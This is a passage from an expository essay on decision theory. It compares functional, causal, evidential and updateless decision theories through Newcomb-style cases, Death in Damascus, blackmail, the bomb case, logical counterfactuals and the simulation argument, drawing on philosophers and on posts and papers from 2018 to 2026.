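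A follower of FDT stays in Damascus because he treats Death's appointment book as depending on the output of his decision procedure. If the output is "stay", Death comes to Damascus and the follower gets nothing. If it is "flee", Death comes to Aleppo and the follower is a dollar worse off.

Their next case comes from Ahmed. Travel is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the man, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. Without the coin he will certainly die, and with it he has an even chance of living, worth $500 − $1 = $499. FDT and EDT recommend buying it. But under the version of CDT that Joyce defends, the man treats Death's location as fixed when he compares his options. Whatever probability he gives to each city, going to the city where Death is less likely to be seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, worth $500 or more. So he declines the coin to save a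 dollar, although he knows he will die without it.

This is a serious problem for that version of CDT, whatever one thinks about taking one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version might recommend the coin, so it adds a case meant to cover every standard version. In it, the man can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If Death finds him there, he gets to talk to the gods, which he values at $1,501, for a net gain of $500. If Death goes elsewhere, he survives but is $1 worse off overall.

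| The man goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city is better than Olympus in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death is always where the man is, so he can receive only $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, and a follower of FDT therefore climbs.

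The Olympus case is less independent of Newcomb's problem than it looks. It too has a dominated option that gives the best outcome when the prediction is right, and a causal theorist can say that a man who meets Death on Olympus would have been $500 better off in Damascus. Readers who take both boxes have the same reason to avoid Olympus. The random coin case is therefore better evidence against CDT. Neither case favours FDT over EDT, and Soares and Levinstein rely on XOR Blackmail to make that argument.

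Two further examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus* show how much FDT's advice depends on the graph. In the first, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein treat psychopathy as depending on how one would act, so it varies with the output of the decision procedure, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. In the second, a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a tyrant and also makes them miss. Here they let the lesion interfere with which procedure controls the act, and FDT recommends shooting, even though people who shoot may do worse on average. They acknowledge that one could model the button in the second way too, so someone has to decide whether psychopathy is more like a prediction or more like a lesion before FDT can give advice.

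### How the theories compare

The table gives each theory's recommendation at the moment of choice. By then, the player in the transparent-box problem has seen a full box, the hitchhiker has reached the city, and the coin in the mugging has landed tails. An asterisk marks a recommendation that is disputed or depends on details the theory leaves open.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
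| Newcomb's boxes | One box* | Both | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes | Both | Both | One box* | One box | One box |
| Smoking case | Abstain* | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke* | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Cooperate* | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay* |

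The tickle defence would reverse all three of the marked recommendations for EDT. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* claims that a TDT hitchhiker pays, and by the same reasoning a TDT player would leave the visible $1,000 behind. But a TDT agent who treats her safe arrival as settled, as she treats the coin in the mugging, would refuse to pay, and one who treats the full box as settled would take both boxes. UDT recommends smoking only if, under the agent's mathematical intuition, the gene is independent of the agent's policy, and it recommends paying Omega only if the agent's prior doesn't give too much weight to beings like No-mega. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the mugging, but their rule recommends paying if the agent's graph links Omega's prediction to her output for "tails", because she does not update on how the coin landed.

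## 2018 to 2026: objections to functional decision theory

In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that the theory had gaps and gave "insane recommendations".

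### Paying a blackmailer, having children

In Schwarz's blackmail case, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She approaches only people she expects to pay, and she is almost always right. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. CDT and EDT both recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, because if your decision procedure produced "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have foreseen it and left you alone. Schwarz answers that she has already made her demand, so avoiding blackmail is not one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises both accept.

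FDT's defenders compare policies as they looked before the blackmailer acted. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, part of an exchange between two bloggers, supposes that she errs once in a googol cases (1 followed by 100 zeros) and that exposure costs $1,000,000. Someone who would pay almost certainly loses $1, while someone who would refuse has a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. Refusing is clearly the better policy on these figures, but only because the blackmailer errs so rarely. If she is wrong about either kind of person with probability e, payers lose (1 − e) × $1 on average and refusers lose e × $1,000,000. Refusing is better only when e is below about one in a million. If she erred once in a thousand cases, refusers would lose $1,000 on average, and FDT would recommend paying.

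FDT's verdict in another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, is harder to defend in this way. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he might never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, life with children 60 and never existing 0, and that an output of "no children" would have given him only an even chance of being born (figures invented here). Under FDT, having no children is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and having them is worth 60. A follower of CDT with the same father has no children and has a life worth 100.

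Heighn, one of the two bloggers, replied that the case punishes followers of FDT, as his opponent reports in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. The father follows FDT whatever theory his son follows, so only a son who follows FDT puts his own birth at risk by choosing to be childless. In a fairer version, father and son follow the same theory, and with the same figures, sons average 60 in FDT families and 50 in CDT families. The correction is reasonable, but Schwarz's original case still shows that a follower of CDT can do better than a follower of FDT when other people follow FDT. The lone CDT program in the tournament of TDT programs had the same advantage.

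Schwarz concedes that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But if he were designing an agent, he would make it follow CDT and care about other people. In his prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she counts ten years in total for confessing, whatever the clone does, and either two or ten for staying silent, so CDT can recommend silence. Likewise, a man too proud to pay blackmail will rarely receive a demand. But concern for others gives nobody a reason to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would take both boxes there, and he thinks such situations practically never arise.

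### A bomb in plain view

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, described a case with a much worse outcome. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise left the left box empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and her note says that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that someone has predicted.

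CDT and EDT imply that you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you should take the left box, which contains the bomb, because if your procedure had given the output "left", the simulation would have taken the left box too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act would bring, you should choose the act with the best result.

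The story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the predictor learned only what you do when there is no bomb. A bomb then means she has made her very rare mistake, and FDT also recommends paying. The objection works only if the simulation also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) therefore specifies that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing one.

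Abram Demski, who works on decision theories like FDT, defended its advice in comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the situations that account produces. Suppose you consider burning to death as bad as losing $10 trillion. A policy of taking the left box even when you see a bomb has an expected cost of $10 trillion divided by a trillion trillion, which is a hundred-billionth of a dollar. A policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. Taking the left box is the worse policy only if you consider burning to death worse than losing $10²⁶.

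Demski compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler cannot withdraw the bet after losing. The counterfactual mugging is a closer comparison, since there too the best policy requires an act that brings only a loss when the time comes to do it. Demski's calculation proves that someone who could commit herself before the prediction should commit to taking the left box. It does not explain why a person who made no such commitment should now burn to death, and causal theorists since Gauthier have denied that the merits of a policy settle whether to carry it out.

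Guaranteed Payoffs is also disputed. It implies that the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she is safe in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay, even if she cares only about herself, has already rejected the principle. They can still think it wrong to take the box with the bomb, but then they need a rule that distinguishes the two cases, and FDT does not contain one.

None of these cases counts against taking one box in the original problem. The opaque box is closed, so the player has observed nothing that depends on the prediction and does not know for certain what each act would bring. A follower of EDT can take one box in the original problem and still pay the blackmailer, remain childless and avoid the bomb.

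### The volunteer who knows her number

Some of FDT's defenders say that seeing a bomb does not prove there is one, because you might be the predictor's simulation. (Causal theorists can use the same idea to defend taking one box.) Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the same advice as FDT here, explained in a comment on MacAskill's essay why this argument fails for someone who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her. She should therefore take the right box.

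UDT cannot give this answer. It ranks complete histories of the world, which do not mark anyone as "me", so an agent that follows UDT in effect cares about its copies. Dai thought this was acceptable for an artificial intelligence, which its builders need not make selfish, but a problem for humans, who probably are selfish in this way. Another reader objected that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai replied that she could say she had made no such commitment, and he was not sure how to answer her.

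*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, gives an example with lower stakes. A thousand agents use the same deterministic decision procedure and cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer receives $1 million, while volunteers receive nothing. When all the agents have exactly the same information, they all make the same choice. Either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets nothing, so not volunteering is better.

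Now suppose each agent has a number from 1 to 1,000 and knows it. An agent that chooses a whole policy can adopt "volunteer if your number is 1, and otherwise don't". The average payoff is then (999 × $1,000,000 − $1)/1,000, or about $999,000. Followers of CDT and EDT still never volunteer, so they get nothing. According to the post, the version of FDT that chooses a single act should do no better, because it would treat the decisions of differently numbered agents as independent. Agents that could volunteer at random would do slightly worse than those with this policy, averaging about $992,000 if they volunteered with the best probability, about 0.7%.

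Agent 1 has to pay $1 so that 999 others can become millionaires, although it knows its number and will get nothing back. It pays because the policy looked best to an agent that did not yet know its number. An agent that cared only about its own money and already knew that it would be Agent 1 would have no reason to adopt FDT.

The agents must also agree on who volunteers. There are a thousand equally good policies, one for each volunteer, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to break the tie. Agents with identical procedures will break it in the same way. But suppose each agent independently had an even chance of using a rule that picks the lowest number or the highest. Agent 1 would volunteer only if it had the first rule, and agent 1,000 only if it had the second, so a quarter of the time nobody would. To coordinate, the agents must therefore share both FDT's general rule and the details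 of a procedure, including some that have nothing to do with good reasoning.

### When two systems compute the same thing

It may not even be clear when two procedures compute the same function. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator may work out the answer and then reverse its sign. Or people there may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it computes the same function as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines settles which is true. If he is right, whether a predictor's simulation computes the same function as the player also depends on how someone chooses to interpret it, and so does FDT's advice.

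A loose definition of "the same computation" causes a different problem. On many accounts, a physical process carries out a computation whenever its states can be matched with the computation's steps. Some part of the American economy might then happen to match the player's decision procedure, so when she imagined choosing differently, she would also have to imagine a different economy.

The calculators are less of a problem for FDT than MacAskill suggests. On either interpretation, the foreign machine's display depends on the sum, and someone who knows one display can work out the other. A graph with a node for the sum would connect both machines to it. The example about the economy is more serious, and Demski agreed that a good account of computation must avoid such matches. He added that other people need one too. For instance, anyone who believes that an animal suffers because of what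 its brain computes has to assume that there are facts about what brains compute. Such people have a reason to expect a solution, though the problem remains unsolved by this argument.

MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not compute anything like the player's decision. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could base its prediction only on where the player comes from. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of a problem that was supposed to motivate it.

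As it stands, the example does not separate FDT from EDT. Suppose 90% of Scots and 10% of English people take one box, and the predictor fills the box only for Scots. A player who knows she is Scottish knows the box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The theories disagree only if the predictor relies on a trait the player cannot detect in herself. The case then resembles the smoking case with the hidden gene, where many one-boxers already agree that the correlation is no reason to give up smoking. Demski accepted that FDT might recommend taking both boxes when the predictor uses such weak methods, and he did not think this was clearly a mistake.

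MacAskill answered that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. This objection applies to the original problem, since Nozick's predictor might model the player's reasoning or only look for a telltale sign. A one-boxer who relies on EDT needs to know only that the predictor is usually right about people like her, while one who relies on FDT also needs to know how the predictor makes its predictions.

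The same distinction leads MacAskill to object that FDT's advice changes abruptly. In one case, a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it recommends smoking. In a second case, somebody observes this process, infers that the player will take one box and puts the money in. FDT seems to recommend taking one box here, because someone is now making a prediction. Many other cases lie between these two, with observers who understand more or less of what they are doing. At some point, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice.

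Demski replied that every expected utility theory changes its advice when one option's value overtakes another's. This is a good answer only if dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the probability that the contents of the box vary with the output of your decision procedure rather than being fixed. One-boxing then gains an expected $1,000,000 × d and costs $1,000, so FDT would switch to one box when d passes 0.001. The two options are worth almost the same at that point, so the switch is not strange. But if an observer either computes your function or does not, one small change raises the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to almost $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for measuring partial dependence, so FDT cannot yet use Demski's reply.

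### Supposing what cannot happen

FDT requires the player to suppose something impossible, even when it is clear that the predictor has run her decision procedure. A deterministic program can give only one output for a given input, so any other output is logically impossible. But to compare its options, the program has to consider what would follow from each.

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to illustrate how hard counterfactual claims are to check. A customer sues a delivery robot that had promised to take the shortest route. The pizza took an hour, and the customer has found a route that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot insists that this route would have taken six hours. No observation can refute the robot's claim, because the delivery it describes never happened and, if the robot is deterministic, never could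 have.

Schwarz pointed out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, but only to derive a contradiction and reject them. Along the way, they accept anything that follows. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. A player who remained certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic would also break the rules of probability, because she would give probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they entail, that her procedure does not give the output she is supposing. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed, such as whether FDT still gives the same answers to other problems when she supposes that it gives a different answer to one.

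*Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates that there is more than one way to imagine a false sum, using Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Taken literally, the supposition implies, after two subtractions, that 0 is not equal to 0, and the rest of arithmetic collapses. But the plus sign could instead stand for a slightly different operation that makes an exception for these numbers, which would leave the rest of arithmetic intact.

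The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. He is a causal theorist, but he thinks this objection is weaker than the critics suppose. His argument relies on an ambiguity. "If the tallest person in the room were under five feet" can be about the particular person who is tallest, or about whoever would be tallest in a room of shorter people. Similarly, "if my decision procedure recommended one box" can be about the exact function I use, which could not give a different output, or about whichever procedure I would have had. On the second reading I am supposing something possible, because I could have had a different procedure.

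Kocurek thinks that FDT gives the same advice on this reading, including to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar supposition because the predictor modelled the player's actual procedure. But if she had used a different procedure, the predictor would have modelled that one instead. Their objection applies only to someone who is certain which function she uses and remains certain under every supposition. Few people know themselves that well, although Kocurek allows for exceptions after years of therapy or invasive brain scans. The most important exception is a program that can read its own code, since Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT with such agents in mind.

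For those agents, Kocurek treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, much like giving the plus sign a different meaning. The theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary meanings and rules of logic. The agent's probabilities can then obey the usual rules, which answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. However, the words can be reinterpreted in countless ways, and Kocurek says context must determine which are reasonable. To get FDT's answer, the theorist needs an interpretation that changes the predictor's forecast along with the player's choice and changes nothing else. Kocurek's account explains how such a supposition could make sense, but causal theorists can still ask why it is the one to use.

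### What it would mean to set the output

Vivek Hebbar (2026), in *Operationalizing FDT*, tried to define the operation itself. In an ordinary causal graph, the effects of your act lie in the future, so you cannot have observed them when you choose. In FDT's graph you can. The hitchhiker has observed that she is in the city, although her arrival depended on whether her procedure pays. If she keeps this observation while she considers not paying, she imagines herself safe and $1,000 richer. To pay, she has to forget everything she has observed that depends on her decision. Hebbar also asks whether she should cut the arrows that lead into the decision, as in a causal intervention. The two questions produce four possible theories:

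| | Keep observations that depend on the decision | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the decision | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver, does not burn the $10 |
| Leave the arrows in place | EDT; refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The $10 comes from a variant of XOR Blackmail. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep you alive, but it would be very good news, because it would mean that you won't die soon. Hebbar is unsure whether an agent of the kind he describes could ever find such a proof, or which of the two theories in the right-hand column is better.

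FDT therefore adds rather little to a version of EDT that forgets the same observations. Hebbar wants more than this version of EDT mainly because he thinks a theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", but he is very uncertain whether his own intuitions favour evidence or logical causes. In the original Newcomb's problem, the player has observed nothing that depends on her decision, so all four of his theories recommend taking one box, provided that the graph links the decision to the prediction.

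FDT also needs a way to draw the graph. Researchers can partly work out a causal graph from data by checking which variables become independent once they know the values of others. Hebbar hopes to do the same with logical facts, but a known fact has a probability of 1, so it correlates with nothing. An agent would have to return to a state in which it did not yet know the fact, or else compare proofs, counting two facts as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate proofs combined. One reader noticed that comparing proofs could never reveal a negative dependence, since proving one fact cannot make another harder to prove. Hebbar's own procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then corrects. He says a proper formalisation would have to do without the guess.

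Hebbar's version of FDT has another problem, which it shares with EDT. Suppose a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of having woken before. At each waking she can bet on tails. If the coin lands tails, she wins the bet twice, so she breaks even by risking $2 to win $1. But if she considers tails twice as likely as heads because it produces more wakings, and also counts both wins as results of her decision, she counts the extra waking twice and will risk up to $4 to win $1. To prevent this, Hebbar has the agent never update its probabilities on what it observes, which he considers unfortunate.

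### Whether there is anything to define

In October 2026, jessicata argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that attempts of this kind cannot succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty with impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical. But jessicata thinks it is philosophical, that the question has no well-defined answer, and that FDT is therefore not a well-defined theory.

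The argument concerns what jessicata calls computational logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a program returned a result that it does not return. Some consistent mathematical theories, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove the result of any computation that finishes. If a player's program returns "one box", such a theory can prove that it does. Adding the assumption that the same program returns "both boxes" produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. To get a useful answer, someone has to decide which parts of mathematics to give up, and mathematics does not determine that choice.

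jessicata's earlier post, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, suggested asking instead what source code the agent would have had if it had chosen differently. This is not contradictory, because the agent could have had other code. The proposal resembles Kocurek's reading for ordinary people and has the same limit. An agent that has read its own code must suppose that it would have read something else.

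Demski doubts that any theory can avoid the problem. A deterministic robot that follows CDT and knows its own program also has to consider acts that it will not perform. He adds that if physics is mathematics, a different physical event is also a different mathematical result. His argument is only partly convincing, because the robot can suppose that a fault in its wiring moved its arm while its program gave the same output. Such a fault may be very unlikely, but it is a contradiction only if the robot is certain of its exact physical state and the laws that govern it. FDT, however, requires the output itself to be different. Demski admits that this difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

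A player can take one box without solving this problem. EDT only requires her to ask how likely the box is to be full given each choice, which makes sense as long as she is not already certain what she will do. She would, however, lose FDT's explanation of why she should treat the prediction, but not the smoker's gene, as depending on her choice.

Dai, who helped start this line of work, came to share several of these doubts. jessicata mentions that he briefly criticised logical counterfactuals in 2019. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes him on an asymmetry in his own theory. Ignoring what you have observed fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but he found it unclear what picture of reality would make sense of worlds in which mathematics is different. Dai has since mostly stopped working on decision theory, and he thinks UDT left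 the subject more puzzling than before. One problem he considers unsolved is how humans should use such a theory. A program that knows its own code can treat the connection between its decision and someone else's as a mathematical question, but people can't consult their own code and so have no comparable way to work out how closely a prediction depends on their choice.

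## 1994 to 2026: later answers from causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) requires a player to suppose only that she acts differently, not that a function gives a result it does not give. But this still requires a view of how her choice fits among the causes around it, and causal theorists have disagreed about that since the 1990s. Most of them agree on taking both boxes, and McNamara writes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that all of them do, but two defenders of CDT have argued for taking one, at least in some versions of the game.

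### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that causal and evidential decision theorists can accept the same rule, to maximise expected utility given what you do. In their view, the two sides disagree about the factual question of whether someone who makes a decision intervenes on her own act, in the sense used with causal graphs.

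If the player's choice is just another effect of her earlier state of mind, one-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. If she is intervening, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. When she isn't sure, let i be the probability that she is intervening, whichever option she takes. One-boxing then gains 979,000(1 − i) − 1,000i dollars on average, so she should take both boxes only if i is above about 0.999.

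Treating the question as factual does not help two-boxers. The predictor has forecast the choices of many people who deliberated as freely as the player. If those choices had been interventions, earlier states of mind would not have helped to predict them. The predictor's record is therefore strong evidence that the player is not intervening either. Lewis took both boxes without claiming that his choices had no causes. A causal theorist like him can say that a person should evaluate her options *as if* she were intervening, but that is a claim about how to choose, so the two sides disagree about more than facts.

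### Putting the decision into the graph

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), argued that a causal theorist should take one box. An ordinary causal model of a choice begins with the act and leaves out whatever produced it. Spohn's "reflexive" models also include the decision situation, meaning the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of the act. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the player's decision causes both her act and the predictor's forecast of it. Her decision therefore affects what is in the opaque box, so CDT itself gives an expected $990,000 for deciding on one box and $11,000 for deciding on both. Spohn also used these models to argue that it can be rational to drink Kavka's toxin.

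Timeless decision theory also has the player set something that lies behind the act, namely the result of a computation, which has no date. In Spohn's account, the player instead sets a mental event that causally influences the predictor, so it must come before the forecast, even if the player has not yet thought about the problem by then. Spohn conceded that this sounds strange and may be "the weak part of my account", but he defended it by observing that when we reflect on what to do, we often discover that we had already decided.

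Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tried to remove the oddity by treating the decision as a process that begins when the predictor examines the player and ends when she chooses. They compared it to a golf swing, whose end is not independent of its beginning. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop once the ball has left the club, since following through can no longer improve the shot. But if she plans to stop there, she will hit one bad shot after another. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, another reply to Spohn, also argues for taking one box, but with a causal graph that includes non-causal knowledge.

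The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to both accounts on the grounds that people can reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes and reach a quite different conclusion. The golf comparison explains why it would be a mistake to *plan* to switch, but it is less convincing for a player who thinks of a new reason at the last minute. A golfer who feels a sudden pain when the ball is already in the air loses nothing by stopping. Viger and colleagues answer that even a late change of heart is preceded by signs that the predictor can read. They may be right, but the player cannot alter those signs when she changes her mind. To take one box for Spohn's reason, she must treat something that happened before she considered the question as part of her present decision.

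### A predictor that works from statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue without a definite picture of the predictor. He agrees with Mackie that the right choice depends on how the predictor succeeds but, unlike Mackie, he thinks a real version of the game is possible today, provided the predictor only has to be accurate enough for the theories to recommend different choices.

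His first predictor sorts players into categories, using facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these rates equal by always forecasting one-boxing for the smaller category and also forecasting it for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group. At that accuracy, the expected value under evidential decision theory (EDT) is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

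To become accurate, the predictor must first know how people choose when they believe it is already accurate. Neal supposes that it shows its first players a faked record and adjusts the accuracy it claims until its real accuracy matches. This would be expensive and dishonest, but it requires no new technology. There is also a little evidence that people are predictable in this way. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of the game after a series of prisoner's dilemmas. They later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal points out, these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

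The problem remains genuine only if the player doesn't know both her category and how the predictor treats it. If she knew both, her choice would give her no further evidence about the box, as with MacAskill's Scottish player, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. The predictor can prevent this by hiding its categories or using ones that players know little about. A player can still know some facts about her category. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time and uses two categories, and a player knows that hers contains only 20% of people but has no idea how its members choose. She should think it about 63% likely that the forecast about her is right, well above the 50.05% at which the two theories begin to disagree.

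Neal recommends taking both boxes in this game and argues for it with two simpler cases. In the first, everyone wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and the lesion that causes cancer also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The tickle defence does not help because there is no craving to notice. Neal would smoke anyway. He adds that a follower of EDT would apparently pay a small sum to be tested for the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result.

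In the second case, which he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor treats everyone in a population alike. It fills the box for all of them if most people in the population take one box, and otherwise for none. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of adults in Toronto take one box. You think these equally likely and consider yourself typical. If you take one box, the probability that most people do is

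(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, the probability of getting the million is 0.2 if you take both boxes. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet whatever the majority does, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the argument that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply here.

This is a strong case against relying on EDT alone. It is weaker as an argument about the original game, because it leaves out the individual forecasts that make one-boxers richer than two-boxers. Neal replies that the causes connecting a player's choice with her forecast are too many and too obscure to picture, and that this tempts people to take one box. He argues that if you knew exactly how your upbringing, your reading and your relatives had affected both your choice and the forecast, you would clearly take both. Since this is true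 whatever the causes are, he concludes, you should take both even without knowing them. This resembles the argument from the friend who can see into the box, and one-boxers can again answer that a player with that knowledge faces a different problem.

Neal would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, which he treats like the impersonal case. Lewis had described each prisoner as a rough replica of the other, but Neal points out that each is just as good a replica of anyone else of the same type. EDT can recommend cooperating on quite thin evidence. In Neal's model, it does so unless the prisoner already has knowledge equivalent to having seen 1,000 similar people choose, 500 each way.

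### When you might be the simulation

But Neal argues that a predictor who is right, say, 99.99% of the time must simulate the player's thoughts in detail, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He also accepts functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it works in the right way, whatever it is made of. On that view the simulation is conscious, and its thoughts seem the same from the inside as the player's. So a deliberating player cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Scott Aaronson and Neal had already made this point in the 2000s. Lewis had suggested in 1979 that a predictor could use a replica of the player, but he did not consider that the player might be the replica.

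If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. The table gives the real player's winnings in each case.

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real player takes one box | You are the simulation, and the real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
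| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If you think it equally likely that you are real or simulated, CDT values the gain from taking one box at

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This calculation does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, the gain is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, nearly twice as much, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence about what the other version of you does. A player who may be the simulation may still be in the first of Burgess's two stages.

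Neal does not assume that the two versions must choose alike. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best policy is to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that identical choices are not always best.

### How far the simulation answer reaches

The calculation assumes that the simulation cares about the real player's money. If the simulation doesn't care, CDT again recommends taking both boxes, for the reason Wei Dai gave in the bomb case. Neal finds such indifference hard to make sense of, since the simulation shares nearly all the real player's thoughts and never knows that she isn't real.

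It also assumes functionalism. If a perfect simulation would have no experiences, a player who knows she is conscious also knows she is real. Neal would then treat the simulation like the statistical categories and take both boxes.

Accurate prediction may not require a conscious copy. Suppose 1% of players are so changeable that only a full simulation could predict their choices, and the other 99% are easy to predict. A predictor who was right about the 99% and guessed correctly for half of the rest would be 99.5% accurate overall. Someone who understands the dominance argument and knows that a player finds it convincing can predict that she will take both boxes, without reproducing her experience of thinking it through. Neal himself expects that a predictor could improve its accuracy by using more categories. If such a predictor reached 99% without simulating anyone, CDT would still recommend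 taking both boxes, and two-boxers would still average $979,000 less than one-boxers.

Functional decision theory (FDT) probably gives the same advice as Neal about the statistical predictor and certainly does about the simulation. But FDT and the simulation argument can give different advice if a predictor works out the result of your reasoning without running a copy of you. You cannot be the copy in that case, so CDT gives you no reason to take one box, though FDT may still give you one.

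The argument needs only a small chance that the predictor simulates people. Neal sets aside players who merely suspect this, but his calculation also works for them. If s is the probability that you are the simulation, taking one box gains an average of 1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) dollars, which is positive when s is above about 0.001. A player might think there is a 1% chance that the predictor uses conscious simulations, and that if it does, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. Her s is then 0.005, and one-boxing gains her $4,005 on average. A strict two-boxer can object that Nozick's story rules out being the simulation, because the player knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that on this reading a simulated player is not in a Newcomb problem, but he concludes that a near-perfect predictor would then be impossible.

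### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

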